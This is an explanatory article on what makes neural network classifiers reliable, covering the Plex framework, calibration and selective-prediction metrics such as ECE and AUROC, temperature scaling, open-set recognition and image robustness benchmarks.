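# Uncertainty, Robustness to Distribution Shift and Few-Shot Adaptation as Requirements for Reliable Neural Networks

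## What is asked of a reliable neural network?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. A classifier is a network that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, to one of a fixed list of classes. Researchers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy, the share of correct answers on test examples not used in training. A classifier with high accuracy can still fail the people who rely on it.

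A neural network can be confident in a wrong answer. *Calibration of Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Dokania, 2023) illustrates this with a network that sorts pictures into cats and dogs. The network is mostly right, but its confidence stays high on the pictures it gets wrong and on pictures that show neither animal. A user who sees "cat, 98%" therefore cannot tell whether the answer is correct.

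It can also break when the data come from a new source. *Plex* (Tran, Liu and colleagues, 2022) compares networks that diagnose diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can destroy eyesight, from scans of the retina. The training scans came from patients in the United States. The best single network from earlier work classified 90.9% of new American scans correctly and 86.8% of scans from India, where clinics had used different equipment. But its negative log-likelihood, which averages −log of the probability that the network gave to the right answer (so lower is better), rose from 0.29 to 1.07. The diagnosis was a yes or a no, so giving fifty-fifty odds for every scan would have scored 0.69. The network's probabilities for the Indian scans scored worse than that, even though most of its diagnoses were correct. This can only happen if it gave almost no probability to the right answer in many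 of the cases it got wrong.

A neural network can also need too many labels. A clinic with a small new task may have a few dozen labelled examples, while a network that starts from random weights may need thousands. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small web images in ten classes, Tran and colleagues found that a network starting from random weights needed roughly 200 labelled images to go from 20% to 30% accuracy. A network already trained on other images started at 50 to 60% and needed about ten labels to gain another ten percentage points.

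### Predictions, data and training

A classifier's full output is a *predictive distribution*, written p(y|x): a probability for every possible answer y, given the input x. The network first computes a score z for each class, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(y = k | x) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

With a score of 4 for "dog" and 0 for "cat", the network gives "dog" a probability of about 98%. The largest probability is the network's confidence. The probabilities always sum to one over the listed classes, with no share reserved for "neither", so the network splits them between cat and dog even for a picture of a teapot. An even split would at least be a warning, but the network might equally give one of the classes 98%.

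A test score is informative about later use only if an assumption holds. *Practical Uncertainty Estimation & Out-of-Distribution Robustness in Deep Learning*, a 2020 conference tutorial by Tran, Snoek and Lakshminarayanan, writes it as p_test(y, x) = p_train(y, x), meaning that inputs and answers at test time follow the same joint distribution as in training. Statisticians call such examples independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. Test data that satisfy the equation are *in-distribution*, and data that violate it are *out-of-distribution*. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), calls the same premise the closed-world assumption. Benchmarks usually satisfy it because their makers split one collection into a training part and a test part, but data from a hospital in another country, for example, may violate it.

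When labelled data is scarce, developers usually pretrain a network and then fine-tune it. In *pretraining*, they train the network on a very large general dataset. In *fine-tuning*, they replace its last layer, which produces the class scores, and continue training on the labelled data for the task they care about. A linear probe, which takes less computation, leaves the pretrained network fixed and trains only a simple classifier on its internal features. Tran and colleagues pretrain on as many as 4 billion web images, or use a text network that others had pretrained on hundreds of gigabytes of English from the web. They then fine-tune on one dataset and test on new data from both that dataset and other sources.

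Pretraining makes the word "new" slightly ambiguous. In-distribution and out-of-distribution are defined relative to the fine-tuning data, so a drawing of a dog counts as out-of-distribution after fine-tuning on photographs, even if the pretraining data held thousands of such drawings. Conversely, retina scans can be in-distribution for a network fine-tuned on them, even if they resemble almost nothing in the web images used for pretraining.

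### The definition in the Plex paper

In July 2022, Tran and colleagues at Google and the University of Oxford defined reliability as a model's ability to work consistently across real-world settings. They grouped the requirements into three families. A reliable model should represent its own uncertainty, generalise robustly to new scenarios, and adapt efficiently to new data. They also proposed *Plex*, short for "pretrained large model extensions", a set of modifications meant to make image and text networks more reliable.

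The Plex paper borrows the term loosely from reliability engineering, the discipline that deals with risk assessment, testability and fault tolerance in machines. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) reviews practice in safety-critical fields and notes that they set targets for the probability of catastrophic failure. The Plex definition sets no such threshold, so it allows one network to be more reliable than another but gives no level at which a network counts as reliable.

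To make the families measurable, Tran and colleagues divide them into ten types of task.

| Family | Task type | What the test asks |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Calibration | Does confidence match accuracy? |
| | Selective prediction | How accurate are the results if the network may withhold its least certain answers or pass them to a person? |
| | Open-set recognition | Can a score separate inputs of unknown classes from inputs of known ones? |
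| | Label uncertainty | Where human raters disagree, do the network's probabilities match the split among them? |
| Robust generalisation | In-distribution generalisation | How good are predictions on fresh data from the training source? |
| | Covariate shift | How good are they when the inputs look different but the right answers stay the same? |
| | Subpopulation shift | How good are they on particular groups within the population, often rare ones? |
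| Adaptation | Active learning | How fast does accuracy rise when the network's own probabilities determine which examples people label next? |
| | Few-shot learning | How good are predictions after 1, 5, 10 or 25 labelled examples per class? |
| | Few-shot uncertainty | How good are calibration and open-set recognition after so few examples? |

The tasks use 40 datasets of images and text, 14 for fine-tuning and 26 for out-of-distribution tests. A workshop version of *Plex* instead has ten task types over 36 datasets, and the abstract on Google's publication page has eleven over 36. The paper's description of adaptation includes lifelong learning, in which a network learns one task after another without losing the earlier ones, but none of the ten task types tests it.

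The most ambitious part of the definition is that one model should do well in all these areas "out-of-the-box without requiring any customization for individual tasks". In practice, Tran and colleagues use the same output, p(y|x), across tasks. To detect an unfamiliar class, for instance, they use one minus the network's confidence as the score, where a specialist might design a separate detector. They still fine-tune separately for each dataset, so the weights differ between datasets. They make an exception for open-set recognition without any fine-tuning, where they instead use a distance between the network's internal features. They test adaptation only on image networks.

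Tran and colleagues justify requiring a single model by pointing to fragmentation in earlier research. Much of that work had looked only at accuracy and calibration on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs, and on corrupted copies of it, while methods for open-set recognition often improved detection but did worse on other tasks. A more practical argument seems at least as strong. A hospital cannot choose the right specialist network in advance, because it does not know whether its next odd scan will come from a new camera, a rare group of patients or a condition absent from training. It could run several specialists side by side, though this would take more computing and upkeep, and the definition of reliability does not show that this would be the worse design.

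### Drawings, terriers and coyotes

Tran and colleagues use the example of a network trained on ordinary photographs of dogs to explain how test data can differ from training data.

*Covariate shift* is a change in the distribution of inputs, p_test(x) ≠ p_train(x), that leaves the correct answer for any given input the same, p_test(y|x) = p_train(y|x). It occurs when someone gives this network a drawing of a dog, because a drawn terrier is still a terrier. Scans from a different camera are another example.

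*Subpopulation shift* occurs, for example, when the test set contains only terriers, which were perhaps a small part of the training population. A network may do badly on terriers and still have good average accuracy on the whole population. The usual formal model first samples a subpopulation from a larger population, then samples data from that subpopulation's own distribution. Tran and colleagues also include misleading cues under this heading, since requests in which a familiar cue suggests the wrong category form their own subpopulation. They tested a voice assistant with sentences such as this one: "Will I make it to my current destination on this fuel tank?" An ordinary network classified this question about fuel as navigation, apparently because of the word "destination".

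*Semantic shift* occurs when an input, such as a coyote, belongs to none of the network's classes. Both the inputs and the set of correct answers have changed. A network performs well here if it gives a recognisable signal that the input does not belong.

*Label uncertainty* differs from all of these because more than one label is plausible for the same input. Tran and colleagues illustrate it with dogs that could be either Shih Tzus or Lhasa Apsos. When several people label such a picture they disagree, and their votes form a distribution that researchers can compare directly with p(y|x). For one photograph, the raters' votes came to 0.66 for strawberry and 0.33 for fig, and the Plex network gave 0.67 and 0.23. Researchers call this data uncertainty (or aleatoric uncertainty). More training data would not remove it, but would reduce model uncertainty (or epistemic uncertainty).

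The network should name the breed in the drawing and in the terrier photograph, reject the coyote, and divide its probability between the two lookalike breeds. Assigning low confidence to every unusual input would help it reject the coyote, but would also make its confidence in the drawing's breed too low.

### Borders that depend on convention

Real data do not fit these categories neatly, and researchers classify the same phenomena differently. The paper puts open-set recognition and label uncertainty in the uncertainty family. *Towards Reliability in Deep Learning Systems* (Tran and Lakshminarayanan, 2022), Google's announcement of the same week, lists semantic shift and label uncertainty under robust generalisation, as two of four types of out-of-distribution data. Tran and Lakshminarayanan also co-wrote the paper.

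Tran and colleagues restrict the study of semantic shift to detection because accuracy has no meaning if the right class is missing from the network's list. Yet they report accuracies on one set of retina scans that they classify as semantic shift, those with more severe disease than any in the training data. They can do this because a yes-or-no diagnosis still has a right answer for a severe case. So whether a severe case belongs to a new class or is an extreme member of an old one depends on how the labels are defined. Likewise, the coyote would be a rare subpopulation if the class were "canine".

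*Plex* also has smaller inconsistencies in how it classifies shifts. Its main text treats one collection of sentence pairs from unfamiliar genres as covariate shift, while an appendix treats it as subpopulation shift. The Indian retina scans are classed as covariate shift, although they differ in their patients as well as their cameras. Terminology also varies between researchers. Many use "out-of-distribution detection" for what Tran and colleagues call open-set recognition, and Yang and colleagues count five overlapping fields, including anomaly detection and novelty detection, that have developed largely separately.

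The most consequential convention is that Tran and colleagues count log-likelihood, alongside accuracy, as a measure of robust generalisation. Log-likelihood scores probabilities, so two networks that give identical answers can have very different log-likelihoods if one of them is overconfident. The retina network from the opening example lost four points of accuracy while its negative log-likelihood more than tripled. Most of that damage was to its probabilities, and a reader could fairly call it a failure of uncertainty. Few-shot uncertainty could likewise be counted under either uncertainty or adaptation, and so could active learning, where the network's uncertainty determines which examples to label. These choices affect the scores because Tran and colleagues average the metrics within each family into a family score. Some of any agreement between families may therefore come from metrics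 that could have been placed in either.

### Where the list came from

Research on each of these requirements is older than the work that combines them. Tran and colleagues cite a 1982 paper by Philip Dawid on the well-calibrated Bayesian for calibration, and a 2010 paper by Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener for selective prediction. A textbook on covariate shift existed by 2012, and in 2019 Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published the corrupted copies of ImageNet that became a standard robustness test. Sebastian Thrun wrote about lifelong learning in 1998, Fei-Fei Li and colleagues wrote about learning object categories from single examples in 2006, and Burr Settles surveyed active learning in 2009. The term "out-of-distribution detection" is more recent, and Yang and colleagues date it to 2017.

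The 2020 tutorial by Tran, Snoek and Lakshminarayanan had two themes, uncertainty and out-of-distribution robustness. A year later, Tran and Nado described their Google team's software in the slides *Reliable Deep Learning with Edward2 & Uncertainty Baselines*. The team's mission still named only those two themes, but the slides sorted tasks into six groups: selective prediction, open-set recognition, sequential decision-making, robustness, adaptation and data uncertainty. Sequential decision-making included active learning and problems such as exploration in recommender systems. By July 2022, the six groups had become three families. Active learning had moved to adaptation, and the other sequential decision-making tasks were no longer included.

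Adaptation is thus a later addition to the definition of reliability, and it is not generally accepted. *Benchmark for Uncertainty & Robustness in Self-Supervised Learning* (Bui and Maifeld-Carucci, 2022) cites *Plex*, released a few months earlier, but names only uncertainty and robust generalization as necessary conditions for reliable machine learning. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) lists six dimensions (consistency, robustness, predictability, safety, recoverability and governability), none of which is learning from few examples. Such learning is arguably a matter of efficiency, which would be a reason to leave it out. The argument for including it is that users do retrain their networks, so a network that stops working once it is adapted is not reliable for them.

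Other lists are longer. Some add adversarial robustness, which is resistance to inputs that an attacker has altered to cause errors. None of the ten Plex tasks tests this, although Yang and colleagues would count such inputs as covariate shift. Some add fairness, which Tran and Nado had treated as an example of subpopulation shift. Others add efficiency, such as how quickly a network produces an answer. A later study of image classifiers compares them on nine dimensions.

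## How do we measure whether a network knows its own uncertainty?

Tran and colleagues place four types of task under uncertainty. Each type has its own score, and a network can do very well on one and poorly on another. All the scores start from p(y|x), and most use only the network's confidence.

### Ambiguous data and limited knowledge

Low confidence can come from data uncertainty, as with the two lookalike breeds, or from model uncertainty, as with a breed of which the network saw only a few examples in training. A single predictive distribution does not show which reason applies. One common way to find out is to train several networks from different random starting weights, called an ensemble, and compare their outputs. Suppose two such networks both give a picture 50% for Shih Tzu and 50% for Lhasa Apso. They agree that it is ambiguous. Now suppose that one gives 99% to Shih Tzu and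 the other gives 99% to Lhasa Apso. The average is again fifty-fifty, but the networks contradict each other, which points to missing knowledge. Entropy, H(p) = −Σ_k p_k log p_k, measures how spread out a distribution is, and it puts numbers on the difference:

H(average prediction) = average of H(each prediction) + disagreement

The left side is 0.69 for both pictures, but the disagreement is zero for the first. For the second, each network's own entropy is only about 0.06, and disagreement makes up the rest. A weakness of the method is that networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake with high confidence.

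### Two models with the same accuracy

Most scores do not capture this distinction and measure only how confidence relates to correctness. Even so, they can disagree widely. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 80 right. Model A gives every answer a confidence of 0.80, while Model B gives its right answers 0.95 and its wrong answers 0.85.

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), a researcher sorts the N answers into bins of similar confidence, B_1 to B_M, and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin by its size:

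ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / N) × |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

All of Model A's answers fall into one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.80, so its ECE is zero. Model B's 80 right answers fall into one bin with confidence 0.95, and its 20 wrong answers fall into another with confidence 0.85, so its ECE is 0.8 × |1 − 0.95| + 0.2 × |0 − 0.85| = 0.21.

The AUROC for separating right from wrong answers is the probability that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half:

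AUROC = P(c_right > c_wrong) + ½ P(c_right = c_wrong)

Model A produces only ties, so it scores 0.5, which is chance level. Model B scores a perfect 1. Tran and colleagues call this measure "calibration AUROC". The name is confusing because the measure depends only on the order of the confidences. Halving every confidence would ruin a network's calibration without changing its AUROC.

If the models may withhold 20 answers, Model A has no basis for choosing which. On average it withholds 16 right answers and 4 wrong ones, so its accuracy on the remaining 80 is still 80%. Model B withholds its 20 errors.

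| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| ECE (lower is better) | 0 | 0.21 |
| AUROC, right against wrong | 0.5 | 1 |
| Accuracy after withholding 20 answers | 80% | 100% |

Which model has better uncertainty estimates depends on the user. An insurer who must set money aside for the expected number of errors needs Model A, because Model B's average confidence of 0.93 implies 7 errors per 100 cases, when it will make 20. A clinic with time to check 20 of every 100 cases needs Model B. "Good uncertainty" covers several abilities, and a single figure for one of them does not measure the others.

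### Scoring the whole forecast

Researchers can also score the probabilities directly with a proper scoring rule, a score that is best in expectation when the forecaster reports its true beliefs. The two common ones are the negative log-likelihood, already familiar from the retina scans, and the Brier score, which is the average squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the outcome:

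Brier = (1/N) Σ_i Σ_k (p_ik − y_ik)²

Here y_ik is 1 if k is the correct class for example i and 0 otherwise. The Brier score is proper because, for an event with true probability q, a forecast p has expected squared error q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². The slope of this error is 2(p − q), so it is lowest at p = q. The log-likelihood is also proper but penalizes confident errors much more. Giving the right answer a probability of 0.0001 instead of 0.01 doubles the log-likelihood penalty from 4.6 to 9.2 but hardly changes the squared error.

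ECE is not a proper scoring rule. A network that could tell easy questions from hard ones would still get an ECE of zero if it threw that knowledge away and reported its average accuracy every time, as Model A does. The Brier score rewards the knowledge, and a short calculation shows how. Treat the confidence c as a forecast that the answer is right, and let a be the share of right answers among all those given with confidence c. The average squared error in that group is

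a(1 − c)² + (1 − a)c² = (c − a)² + a(1 − a)

The first term is the calibration error. The second, usually called refinement, is smallest when every group is either all right or all wrong, whatever its confidence. Averaged over all groups, the two terms add up to the Brier score for this forecast. Model A's score of 0.16 comes entirely from refinement, while Model B's score of 0.1465 comes entirely from calibration error. Model B also has a slightly better negative log-likelihood, at 0.42 against 0.50 for Model A.

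Metrics can disagree about which model has better uncertainty estimates when the models differ in accuracy. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) gives an example with two models that predict share prices. One is right 95% of the time and always gives a confidence of 0.95. The other is right only 40% of the time but gives 0.6 when right and 0.4 when wrong, so an investor who acts only on the 0.6 forecasts never loses. Log-likelihood, the Brier score and ECE all rank the first model higher, while AUROC ranks the second higher. The paper adds that it is just as easy to construct cases in which AUROC is misleading and ECE is not, and concludes that the choice of metric should depend on the application.

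### The faults of ECE

ECE depends on how the researcher draws the bins. With ten or fifteen bins of equal width, Model B's two confidence levels fall in different bins, and its ECE is 0.21. With five equal bins, 0.85 and 0.95 share the bin from 0.8 to 1, where the mean confidence is 0.93 and the accuracy is 0.80. The same model's ECE is then 0.13, because its overconfidence on wrong answers and underconfidence on right ones partly cancel out.

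Small samples cause a different error. The accuracy in a bin fluctuates by chance, and the absolute value in the formula counts every fluctuation as miscalibration. If Model A had a true 80% chance of being right on each of 100 new questions, its ECE would average about 0.03 even with perfect calibration. Differences of a percentage point or two between networks mean little unless the test set is large.

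Label imbalance can make ECE useless. Tran and colleagues used a dataset of Wikipedia comments for detecting toxic language, and about 10% of those comments are toxic. A model that calls every comment harmless with 90% confidence would have about 90% accuracy and an ECE near zero, but it would never find a toxic comment. Tran and colleagues left the toxicity datasets out of their ECE figures for this reason.

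Researchers have proposed many alternatives to ECE. Equal-mass binning puts the same number of answers in each bin, which avoids nearly empty bins. Classwise versions check the probability of every class, while ECE checks only the top one. Other methods replace the bins with smooth density estimates, or compare cumulative distributions with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A Benchmark Study on Calibration*, tested how much the choice of measure matters on 117,702 trained networks (39,234 small convolutional designs, each trained on three image datasets). Most measures ranked the networks in much the same order as ECE, despite its known faults. The exception was the classwise error with equal-mass bins, which correlated negatively with the standard measures on a reduced version of ImageNet. The general agreement is reassuring for comparisons between similar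 networks, but measures that agree can still miss the same problems.

No single measure has replaced ECE. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, still use it as their main measure, but with 15 equal-mass bins, and they check their findings against the Brier score and the log-likelihood. Reporting a proper scoring rule and an AUROC alongside ECE seems safest, since both would reveal a model that, like Model A, always reports the average.

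The 2022 Plex results show why both ECE and AUROC are needed. The image networks' average ECE on in-distribution test data was below 2.5% and fell as the networks grew, and the Plex modifications roughly halved the ECE of an unmodified network. But on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for separating right from wrong answers worsened, from 93.6% for the small and medium Plex networks to 89.2% for the largest. On ImageNet, the largest reached 87.7%, and Galil and colleagues soon found 18 publicly available networks that did better, two of them small.

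Developers also cannot assume that a network design that is well calibrated on one dataset will stay well calibrated after training on another. When Tao and colleagues ranked their networks by ECE, the order on CIFAR-10 correlated little with the order on CIFAR-100, although both datasets consist of small web images.

### Withholding the least certain answers

Selective prediction turns AUROC's abstract ordering into a decision. The user sets a threshold, the network answers only when its confidence reaches the threshold, and a person or another procedure handles the rest. Coverage is the share of inputs that the network answers, and selective accuracy is its accuracy on those:

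coverage = P(c ≥ threshold)

selective accuracy = P(answer is right | c ≥ threshold)

Moving the threshold traces an accuracy–rejection curve. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare such curves with the best that any ordering could achieve. A classifier with overall accuracy a can be 100% correct at any coverage up to a, if it answers only the questions it gets right. At higher coverage it must also answer some questions it gets wrong, and the best possible selective accuracy is a divided by the coverage. With an accuracy of 80% and a coverage of 90%, the limit is 89%. Model B's curve matches this limit at every coverage.

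Real networks fall below it, and Rabanser and Papernot attribute the shortfall to five sources: unavoidable noise in the labels, a model too weak for the task, errors in ranking, the finite size of the test set, and a remainder that includes changes in the data. Only the ranking errors are a failure of the confidence score itself, so a low curve does not prove that the uncertainty estimates are bad. If two breeds look identical in a photograph, an ideal network will still be wrong half the time, and no score can be used to predict which answers will be wrong.

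Galil and colleagues compared 523 ImageNet classifiers by measuring each network's coverage, the share of images it could classify at a required accuracy when limited to those it was most confident about. The best, a Vision Transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches), reached 99% accuracy at 47% coverage. EfficientNet-V2-XL, a convolutional network, could not reach even 95% at any coverage. Another Vision Transformer had lower overall accuracy than EfficientNet-V2-XL but stayed above 95% at every coverage below 50%. Choosing between these two by overall accuracy would therefore select the worse network for applications that can set aside uncertain images but need high accuracy on the rest.

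Tran and colleagues also measure the combined accuracy when an oracle, which stands in for a human expert who is always right, answers the questions that the network withholds. With 20 referrals, Model A and the oracle together would reach 84% on average, and Model B and the oracle 100%, so even random referral helps a little when the expert is perfect. On their retina scans from India, the accuracy–rejection curves of all the networks rose and then fell. Past the peak, withholding more of the scans with the highest uncertainty lowered the accuracy on the rest, which means the networks had assigned their lowest uncertainty to some of their mistakes.

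Answers can be ranked by scores other than confidence, which in this role is usually called maximum softmax probability, but confidence has proved hard to beat. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested the idea that a prediction is trustworthy if it stays the same after small changes to the image, such as a slight rotation or blur. On clean images, the resulting score detected errors less well than confidence did for every type of network in the study. For convolutional networks with fixed features, its AUROC was 0.057 lower, and it required 8 to 15 times as much computation. The checks did help in some cases where confidence was misleading, notably on images that an attacker had altered.

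### Temperature scaling

The simplest repair for poor calibration is temperature scaling. After training, a developer divides all the network's class scores by one positive number T, the temperature, before applying the softmax:

p(y = k | x) = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The developer chooses the temperature T that gives the best log-likelihood on labelled examples held back from training. A temperature above 1 lowers every confidence, and a temperature below 1 raises every confidence. For the network with scores of 4 for "dog" and 0 for "cat", T = 2 lowers the confidence from 98% to 88%. The same class still has the highest score, so accuracy does not change.

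With two classes, temperature scaling also cannot change the order of the confidences. The confidence is 1 / (1 + exp(−g/T)), where g is the gap between the two scores and T is the temperature, so a larger gap means higher confidence at every temperature. AUROC and the accuracy–rejection curve therefore do not change, while ECE may fall a great deal.

With many classes this no longer holds, because the confidence depends on the gaps to all the other classes:

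confidence = 1 / (1 + Σ_j exp(−g_j / T))

Changing the temperature T can change which of two images gets the higher confidence. In one image, the top class has a single serious rival, whose logit is 1 lower. In another, the top class has ten rivals, whose logits are each 3 lower. At T = 1, the first image gets a confidence of 0.73 and the second 0.67. At T = 0.5, the first gets 0.88 and the second 0.98. The order reverses because lowering the temperature shrinks the combined weight of many distant rivals faster than the weight of one close rival.

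Studies disagree about whether calibration changes how a network ranks its predictions by confidence. Kalita and Singh write that temperature scaling leaves the ranking unchanged, which is true in general only for two classes. Rabanser and Papernot conclude that calibration by an increasing function rarely alters the ranking, though they note that earlier studies disagree about whether calibration helps selective prediction. Galil and colleagues, who studied classifiers with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, found that temperature scaling usually improved AUROC. The networks that improved tended to have a fitted temperature below 1, while those with a temperature above 1 more often got worse. Temperature scaling also worsened ECE in some networks, because the fitting procedure optimises log-likelihood, which can improve while ECE gets worse.

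Some other methods, such as Platt scaling, do guarantee the order. Platt scaling corrects each confidence using a fitted S-shaped curve that always rises, so two answers can never swap places. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, Byun (2026) applied it to models that answer questions about medical images, and it reduced the calibration error while AUROC stayed the same. To improve AUROC as well, Byun had to add new information about whether an answer had any basis in the image.

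Poor calibration is usually easier to fix than an inability to separate right answers from wrong ones. Model B gives its right answers a confidence of 0.95 and its wrong ones 0.85, so a sufficiently flexible increasing function could fix its calibration completely by mapping 0.95 to 1 and 0.85 to 0. No function of Model A's confidence can separate its right answers from its wrong ones, because they all have the same confidence. Fitting a correction requires labelled examples that resemble the data the network will later process, and a correction fitted on data from one source can fail on data from another.

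### Inputs from unknown classes

For open-set recognition, Tran and colleagues score each input by one minus its maximum softmax probability and evaluate this score by its AUROC. The AUROC here is the probability that a random input from an unknown class scores higher than a random input from a known class. It does not depend on whether the network classifies the known inputs correctly.

The largest Plex image network scored 0.997 at telling CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers, but only 0.831 with ImageNet as the known data and Places365, a collection of scenes, as the unknown. Most of this difference comes from the choice of datasets. An unmodified network of the same size, pretrained on the same images, scored 0.996 and 0.828, so the Plex modifications added 0.001 on the easy pair and 0.003 on the hard one. Changing which output was used to detect unknown images made a bigger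 difference. The unmodified network reached 0.880 on the hard pair with its largest raw score z_k in place of the softmax probability. This fits poorly with the requirement that a single output should serve every task, although the same change gave Plex no gain.

A test that controls the difficulty gives a clearer picture. *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) builds one for 525 ImageNet networks. It starts from the thousands of classes in the larger ImageNet-21k collection and removes those that overlap with the network's own, such as "bear" for a network that knows "brown bear". For each remaining class, it averages the network's confidence over 150 images. It then sorts the classes by this average, forms eleven groups of 1,000 classes each, from the least to the most confusing, and tests the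 network on separate images.

Detection got worse from group to group for all the networks and came close to chance on the hardest. Every network labelled more than half the pictures of viceroy butterflies as monarchs, which viceroys closely resemble. Some of the decline in detection follows from the design, because each network's hardest group consists of the classes on which it is most confident. Still, the results show that a network with an AUROC of 0.99 on an easy pair can do much worse on harder classes. A user who expects new classes that resemble known ones, such as a new disease that looks like a familiar one, should test detection on similar cases.

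### Agreement with human disagreement

All the measures so far assume one right answer per input. To compare the raters' votes on an ambiguous image, h, with the network's prediction, p, Tran and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over images:

KL(h ‖ p) = Σ_k h_k log(h_k / p_k)

The KL divergence between the raters' label distribution and the network's predicted distribution is zero only if the two are identical. For the photograph whose raters split 0.66 to 0.33 between strawberry and fig, Plex's probabilities of 0.67 and 0.23 contribute about 0.11. A network that gave 0.98 to strawberry and 0.01 to fig would contribute about 0.89. Accuracy would not distinguish the two networks, because both give the same top answer. Among the measures here, this one comes closest to isolating data uncertainty.

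The obstacle is the cost of collecting human votes. CIFAR-10H supplies an average of more than 50 votes per image for the CIFAR-10 test set, but those images are so easy that the Plex networks classify over 99% of them correctly. Tran and colleagues therefore built a larger set, ImageNet ReaL-H, from the raw votes of an earlier relabelling project. Raters in that project never saw images for which a group of models all agreed with the original label, and Tran and colleagues counted those images as unanimous. If people would have disagreed about some of them, a network can score better on the benchmark by missing that disagreement. Plex did well on the new set and less well on CIFAR-10H. The component that helped most was a last layer that lets the estimated label noise vary between images.

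### Calibration of recent vision models

For years, studies usually found that modern networks were overconfident. Hekler and colleagues report that ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, three newer designs with extensive pretraining, are underconfident on in-distribution ImageNet data. ConvNeXt classified 86.2% of images correctly with an ECE of 0.094, while an older Vision Transformer classified 81.8% correctly with an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling, fitted separately to each network, reduced ECE to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the Vision Transformer, so the newer network went from much worse to slightly better on this measure. On four biomedical datasets, however, convolutional networks, old and new, were better calibrated than transformers, which again suggests that results from web images do not automatically carry over to other domains.

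Vision-language models such as CLIP and SigLIP classify an image by its similarity to a written description of each class. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) reports that the raw similarities give nearly uniform probabilities, which makes the models underconfident without a suitable temperature. Because the similarities lie between −1 and 1, a softmax over the raw similarities for 1,000 classes can never give any class more than about 0.7%. With a suitable temperature or an added classifier, calibration can be very good. In the 523-classifier study, the best CLIP variant had an ECE of 1.3%, lower than 96% of the networks.

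Lin, Haghighat and colleagues (2025), in *Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models*, nevertheless describe the same kind of model as prone to giving wrong answers with high confidence. The two claims are compatible, because a temperature can correct the overall level of confidence and still leave some wrong answers ranked above right ones. In their tests, several methods that represent images and texts as probability distributions often detected errors less well than plain softmax confidence. Their own method, which also checks whether an image resembles the training images of the predicted class, detected errors better than both.

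Overconfidence is still common among models that write out answers to questions about images. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave all 2,000 test answers a confidence above 0.9, with a mean of 0.999, but got only 55.6% right. Its ECE was therefore about 0.44, and its confidence varied too little for any threshold to usefully separate right answers from wrong ones. The paper notes that part of this result may come from how it computed confidence from very short answers. Byun found that neither larger models nor different prompts removed the overconfidence on medical images. When *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) had models state their confidence in words, most were overconfident, but OpenAI's o3 was well calibrated.

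Model B's pattern also occurs in practice. *A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (2026) examined seven models that reconstruct a three-dimensional scene from images and give a confidence for every pixel. Within an image, all seven gave lower confidence where their errors were larger. However, they were overconfident wherever the data allowed a check, especially where their confidence was highest. A correction with two constants, fitted for each model and dataset, removed most of the overconfidence without changing the ranking. The correction was accurate for a dataset as a whole but not for single scenes, and the researchers found no way to predict a scene's spread of errors without labels from that scene.

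## How do we measure robustness to distribution shift?

Researchers measure robustness by testing a trained network on data that differ from its training data in some known way. They then compare the result with the network's accuracy on ordinary test data, called clean accuracy. Most of the image tests use ImageNet classes, so researchers can test a network trained on ImageNet without modifying the network.

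### What the test sets change

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave et al., 2020) distinguishes synthetic shifts, which researchers make by altering existing images, from natural shifts, which use unaltered images. Of the five widely used tests below, only ImageNet-C uses synthetic shifts.

| Test set | What differs from ImageNet | How its makers built it |
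|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | Image quality | They added noise, blur, simulated fog and snow, and compression to ImageNet test images |
| ImageNetV2 | As little as possible | They repeated ImageNet's collection procedure to gather new photographs |
| ImageNet-R | Style | They collected art, cartoons, toys and other renditions of ImageNet classes |
| ImageNet-A | Difficulty | They downloaded labelled images from sites such as Flickr and kept those that one network misclassified |
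| ObjectNet | Viewpoint, position and scene | They gathered pictures of objects in varied scenes, with 113 classes that overlap with ImageNet's |

ImageNetV2 is a useful control because people do about equally well on the original ImageNet photographs and the new ones, while networks lose accuracy. ImageNet-A scores need more careful interpretation because its makers used a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, to select the images. As a result, weaker networks score near chance and stronger ones improve steeply, so a low score partly reflects how the images were chosen.

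Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions and found that robustness to synthetic shifts predicted robustness to natural shifts weakly at best. Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, tried to make image corruption more realistic. They produced 202,000 images by displaying 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a screen in a dark room and photographing them while varying the lighting and the camera's sensitivity, shutter speed and aperture. Training on digital corruptions did not make networks robust to these variations, but adding the new images to the training data improved robustness on ImageNet-C as well. A good choice of camera settings also let a small network perform about as well as much larger ones, so some of the damage can be avoided before the image reaches the network.

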